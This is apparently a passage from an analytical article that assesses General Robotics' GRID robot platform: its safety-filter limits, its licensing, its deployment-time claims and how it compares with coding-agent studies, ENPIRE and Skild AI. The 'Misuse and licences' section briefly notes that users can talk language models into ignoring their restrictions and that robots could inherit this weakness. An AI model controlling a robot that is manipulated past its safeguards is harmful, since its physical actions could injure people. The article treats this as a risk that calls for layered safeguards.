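The guarantee depends on accurate measurements. Suppose the robot's depth model overestimates the distance to the wall by 0.6 metres. When the robot touches the wall, the controller still calculates an *h* of 0.1 and allows it to keep moving forward at 0.1 metres per second. The delay from a cloud model causes the same kind of error. The controller also needs an accurate model of the robot. If the wheels slip on a wet floor, the robot may not slow down as the calculation assumes.

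Designers can add a margin if they know how large the errors may be, but they may not know this for a neural network in an unfamiliar place. Vemprala and colleagues described this open problem in 2023. A barrier function also protects only against the hazards its designer put into *h*. Vemprala and colleagues cited the 2022 paper as an example of research that GRID could help advance. The company's 2025 paper doesn't include a barrier function among GRID's safeguards.

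### Misuse and licences

Someone may also try to make a robot do harm. Users can sometimes talk a large language model into ignoring its restrictions. Robey and colleagues warned that robots could inherit such weaknesses, with worse consequences because robots act in the physical world, according to *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, an article from GRASP Lab, the University of Pennsylvania laboratory where one of them works. In *Science Robotics* in April 2026, they called for layers of safeguards that take account of the robot's situation. Neither GRID paper reports a test with a hostile user.

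The call for layers conflicts little in practice with General Robotics' slogan that safety is not a layer, because a company can plan several layers from the beginning. General Robotics itself suggests adding "validation layers" between skills, but it hasn't published a test of several safeguards working together.

In 2023, Vemprala and colleagues said GRID relied on Responsible AI Licenses to address misuse. These licences let people use software on condition that they avoid certain harmful uses. The instructions for the alpha version, Scaled Foundations' *GRID playground*, placed GRID under such a licence and made it free for non-commercial research. A licence can't stop a robot, but it gives the company grounds to act against a customer who breaks the terms.

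It is unclear whether those terms still apply. SourcePulse's *GRID-playground by GenRobo*, a brief directory entry for the project's code, lists no licence in the later instructions. That is weak evidence about GRID itself, since large customers may have separate contracts. The question matters more now that Kapoor counts defence organisations among the company's customers. Responsible AI Licenses differ in what they forbid, so even if GRID's still applies, only its wording would show whether it restricts military use.

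## Does GRID make robots quicker to put to work?

Kapoor told GeekWire in September 2026 that robot makers build good hardware but often lack the expertise to put it to work in a specific place, such as a shipping terminal. "That last layer is missing," he said. General Robotics sells GRID as that layer and says its AI agents can now build much of it themselves.

### How many robots are idle?

Kapoor's boldest evidence for the missing layer comes from the ScaleApp podcast. According to Isenberg in *One Brain, Infinite Robots*, the episode's written summary, Kapoor spoke to 150 large enterprises that had each spent over $100 million on robotic equipment, and "zero were in production deployment". Their combined spending would be at least $15 billion. The summary doesn't quote Kapoor directly on this or define "production deployment". It is also unclear how he chose the companies, and those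 whose robots already work well have less reason to talk to someone selling a solution.

The claim is hard to believe of robots in general. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts industrial robots in use in 2025 at 5 million, up 9% in a year, with more than 600,000 newly installed. Companies that spend $100 million on robots are among the most likely to own these machines.

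The International Federation of Robotics (2026) uses a broad definition that covers any "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with at least three axes of movement, including an arm that makes the same weld all day. Kapoor was probably talking about robots that use AI to cope with changing surroundings, since Isenberg describes GRID as helping existing robots adapt to "unstructured environments". That would make the claim more plausible, but it would also mean that much of the $100 million per company may have gone on conventional robots that do their jobs.

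Skild AI, a competitor that sells one general control model for many robots, describes the problem similarly. The company said in The Star's *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines* (2026) that engineers typically program a robot for a single repetitive task and must do a lot more work to adapt it to a new process.

### How Auto-Engineering works

General Robotics blames slow deployment on a shortage of specialists and on fragmented software, since each robot tends to come with its own tools, communication protocols and style of programming. Auto-Engineering hands much of the specialists' work to AI agents, roughly as follows:

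1. Agents connect a new robot to GRID, then configure and calibrate it.
2. A user gives GRID a task, and GRID works out which skills the task requires.
3. If a skill doesn't exist yet, GRID chooses a combination of AI models and conventional robotics methods to create it.
4. GRID builds a simulation, then trains and tests the skill there.
5. It installs the skill on the real robot and records how well it performs and where it fails.
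6. It decides what to change, and keeps what it has learned for later robots and tasks.

Part of this existed in 2025, when GRID wrote an obstacle-avoidance program and revised it after simulated crashes. The main additions are automated onboarding and the use of failures from real robots. Jungco (2026) reports in *NVIDIA-Backed GRID* that Forbes described four "harnesses" inside GRID. A harness is the program that connects an AI model to a robot, and the four cover configuration, simulation, skill creation, and deployment with evaluation.

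GRID stores its lessons in knowledge graphs, which are databases of things and the relationships between them. A graph might, for example, link a type of camera to a calibration fault and to the correction that fixed it. The next robot with that camera could start with the correction. General Robotics says it protects customers' data and intellectual property, so a lesson from one customer's site may not always be available at another's.

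The company tested Auto-Engineering in its laboratory by having a robot arm pour from a test tube into a beaker, and then gave it harder versions of the task. Pouring is a sensible test because the right tilt changes as the tube empties, and a robot can't undo a spill.

In one company example, GRID used a short video to recreate a movement in simulation, then generated its own training data, trained the skill and put it on a robot. Koetsier writes in *Nvidia-Backed Robot Platform Says AI Wrote 80% Of Its Code*, a summary of his Forbes article, that a robot's first new task may take a few hours and later ones as little as 10 to 15 minutes. He doesn't link these times to the pouring tests.

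Some of that drop would happen with any method. Once a robot can pour into one beaker, the camera calibration, the simulated bench and the grip on the tube can be reused for the next version. Testing GRID on an unrelated task or a second make of robot would better show whether its knowledge builds up as the company claims. Neither GeekWire nor the company's announcement reports how many pours the robot attempted or how much it spilled.

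### What the published times measure

General Robotics published four durations in September 2026. The last two columns below compare each with the old duration, first counting every calendar hour and then only working hours, at 160 a month or 8 a day.

| Step | Before | Now, "as little as" | Saving, calendar hours | Saving, working hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onboarding a robot | 1 month | 2 hours | 99.7% | 98.8% |
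| Adding an AI model | 3 days | 20 minutes | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| Moving a skill to another form factor | 3 days | 1.5 hours | 97.9% | 93.8% |
| Creating and deploying a new skill | Not given | 2 days | – | – |

Koetsier reports savings of 99.7% for onboarding and nearly 98% for moving a skill, so those figures include nights and weekends. Including them is fair when measuring how long a customer waits, but it exaggerates the work saved. The difference looks small in percentages, but onboarding is 360 times faster by the calendar and 80 times faster in working hours, while moving a skill is 48 times faster by the calendar and 16 times faster in working hours.

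Neither calculation measures labour properly, because General Robotics doesn't say how many people were involved before or after the change. Kapoor told GeekWire that customers' projects used to need a team of experts, so the month a project used to take may have included far more than 160 hours of work. He also said that with Auto-Engineering "we can magnify and accelerate each engineer's capability", which implies that engineers still take part.

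"As little as" also describes the best case. The company's statement would still be true if one robot in twenty took two hours to onboard and the rest took two weeks. SiliconANGLE reported that moving a skill takes "an hour and a half at most", which presents the minimum as a maximum. It also described the two hours as the time needed to get a robot into production, but onboarding ends when GRID can control the robot, which still has to learn its job. Jungco was more careful, noting that the figures come from the company and that it didn't say how long creating a new skill used to take.

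The time needed to move a skill to a new type of robot must depend heavily on the skill, since object detection transfers far more easily than grasping. The announcement doesn't identify the skill or the robots behind the 1.5-hour figure.

The effect on a whole project depends on how much of its time these steps take. If onboarding takes one month of a six-month project, cutting it to two hours would shorten the project by about 17%.

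Much of the remaining time may go into making the robot reliable. In *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics*, Skild AI recalls that its model took a week to cook its first egg, then two months to do so reliably with different eggs and setups. A robot that repeats a task 1,000 times a day fails 50 times at 95% reliability and once at 99.9%. It also has to keep pace with the people and machines around it. Skild AI argues that a robot with 99.9% accuracy is unusable on a production line if it works ten times too slowly. For its four reported times, General Robotics gives no success rates, working speeds or record of how long the robots kept running afterwards.

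### Coding agents with and without GRID

*Agentic Architectures for Robotics* contains the closest thing to a controlled test of whether GRID makes programming easier. In 2025, the company asked three coding agents to write a program that would make a UR5e arm pick up an object and put it down elsewhere, then repeated the request with parts of GRID removed.

| What the agent could use | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot |
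|---|---|---|---|
| GRID's skills and unified robot API | Worked on attempt 2 | Worked on attempt 1 | Worked on attempt 3 |
| Unified robot API only | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Manufacturer's software only | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Copilot also needed a person's help to start the program. GRID's own interface succeeded on its first attempt, but the company didn't test it without the skills.

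In the second row, the agents still had simple commands for moving the arm, but they couldn't build a working way to find the object and plan a grasp. Success on this task therefore depended on ready-made perception and grasping skills. This fits the company's argument that robot programmers lack the large stock of reliable components that other programmers take for granted.

The company also concluded that a unified robot API is necessary, which the test can't show. That would require a fourth condition, in which agents had the skills but moved the arm with the manufacturer's commands. Agents might have completed the task that way. The test also doesn't show that GRID is better than other toolkits, because no agent had another toolkit. Several of the skills in the paper, including segmentation and grasp prediction, use publicly released models that another toolkit could also provide. The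 sample was also small, with one task and three agents.

Coding agents have improved since then. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) describes RAX, in which an agent explores without hand-designed movement commands, using at most a few goal images or demonstrations. The agent turns the action sequences that work into programs, and has done this with arms, mobile robots and humanoids, both in simulation and on real machines. The strongest agents may therefore no longer have the failures in the bottom two rows. The paper also reports that coding agents' success rates depend on how abstract the robot's interface is, so the design of a toolkit like GRID still matters.

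### NVIDIA's agents and the claim to be first

General Robotics announced GRID as the first robot intelligence platform to "Auto-Engineer Entire Development and Deployment Lifecycle". Three months earlier, researchers from NVIDIA and two universities had described coding agents that trained and tested control software on real robots (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, *ENPIRE*, 2026).

In ENPIRE's first stage, people guide coding agents as they write code that keeps the robot within safe limits, scores each attempt and puts the objects back afterwards. People supply a few minutes of recorded successes and failures and check the results. The agents then work alone. They read research papers, change the training code, test each change on a robot and keep those that raise the success rate. When there are several robots, each agent tests its own ideas and copies the best ones from the others.

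One task was to push a T-shaped block onto a target. A single agent with one robot took about five hours to master it, and eight agents with eight robots took about two. For inserting pins into 4-millimetre holes, the time fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. However, the larger teams used disproportionately more computing, partly because the agents spent time reading one another's work.

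The headline success rate is 99%, but a task counts as a success if the robot completes it within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded on only 44% of them would reach 99%, since 1 − 0.56⁸ ≈ 0.99. The tries weren't independent, because the robot could respond to its earlier failures, and Xiao and colleagues argue that this ability to recover is valuable in itself. On a production line, though, seven failed tries before a success could delay the whole line.

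The project page for *ENPIRE* shows that keeping the robot's behaviour closer to human demonstrations improved its results with the pins by 10.8 percentage points. The timeline labels another gain, of 12.5 points, only "Re-evaluate", which suggests that some of the apparent progress was variation between tests.

In ENPIRE, all three coding agents solved the block-pushing task in simulation, but two of them failed on the real robot, where friction and small movements of the block were less predictable. GRID trains its skills in simulation, which is cheaper and needs no one to reset the scene, so it has to overcome the same gap between simulation and real robots. After the pin task, the agents wrote down what they had learned, and agents that received these notes reached a high success rate at fitting a graphics card into its socket. This result favours General Robotics because GRID's knowledge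 graphs are based on the same idea.

General Robotics was therefore not the first to have AI agents train, test and improve robot skills on real hardware. Its claim to be first could still be true, but only of the "entire" sequence, since Xiao and colleagues used one type of robot and didn't automate the onboarding of others or deploy anything for a customer. The company hasn't shown a full run from onboarding to routine work without an engineer's help.

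### Skild AI's deployments

Skild AI has published more about its commercial use. In September 2026 it reported more than 60 paying customers, against roughly a dozen for General Robotics. Its software runs on hundreds of robots, according to The Next Web's *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*, so the average customer runs it on only a handful. *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (Tutova, 2026) described hundreds of factory machines, but Skild AI's list of uses also includes deliveries, security and food preparation.

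Skild AI's best-known project, with Foxconn and NVIDIA, is to assemble NVIDIA's Blackwell computer systems with pairs of robot arms. In March, the company wrote that "we will ship" the software for these production lines, and by September it said the partners "are deploying" it. It did not say how many robots were working there or for how many hours. Some of its other projects are at an earlier stage, including a pilot of kitchen robots with Mitsui in Japan and work towards deployment at Sumitomo Wiring Systems.

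Skild AI's approach is closer to a monolithic model than GRID's. Its S1 model can learn a task from one video of a person doing it, with a reported success rate of 96% on tasks from its training and 66% on new ones. Skild AI has more customers, but that may reflect its funding rather than a design that is quicker to deploy. It has raised more than $2 billion, about 60 times as much as General Robotics, and can afford to send many more engineers to customers' sites.

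Faster engineering won't shorten every step for either company. The Next Web reports that from 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will require an outside body to assess machines with self-evolving behaviour, instead of accepting the manufacturer's own declaration. Whether a robot running GRID needs such an assessment may depend on how much the agents can change after the robot starts work.
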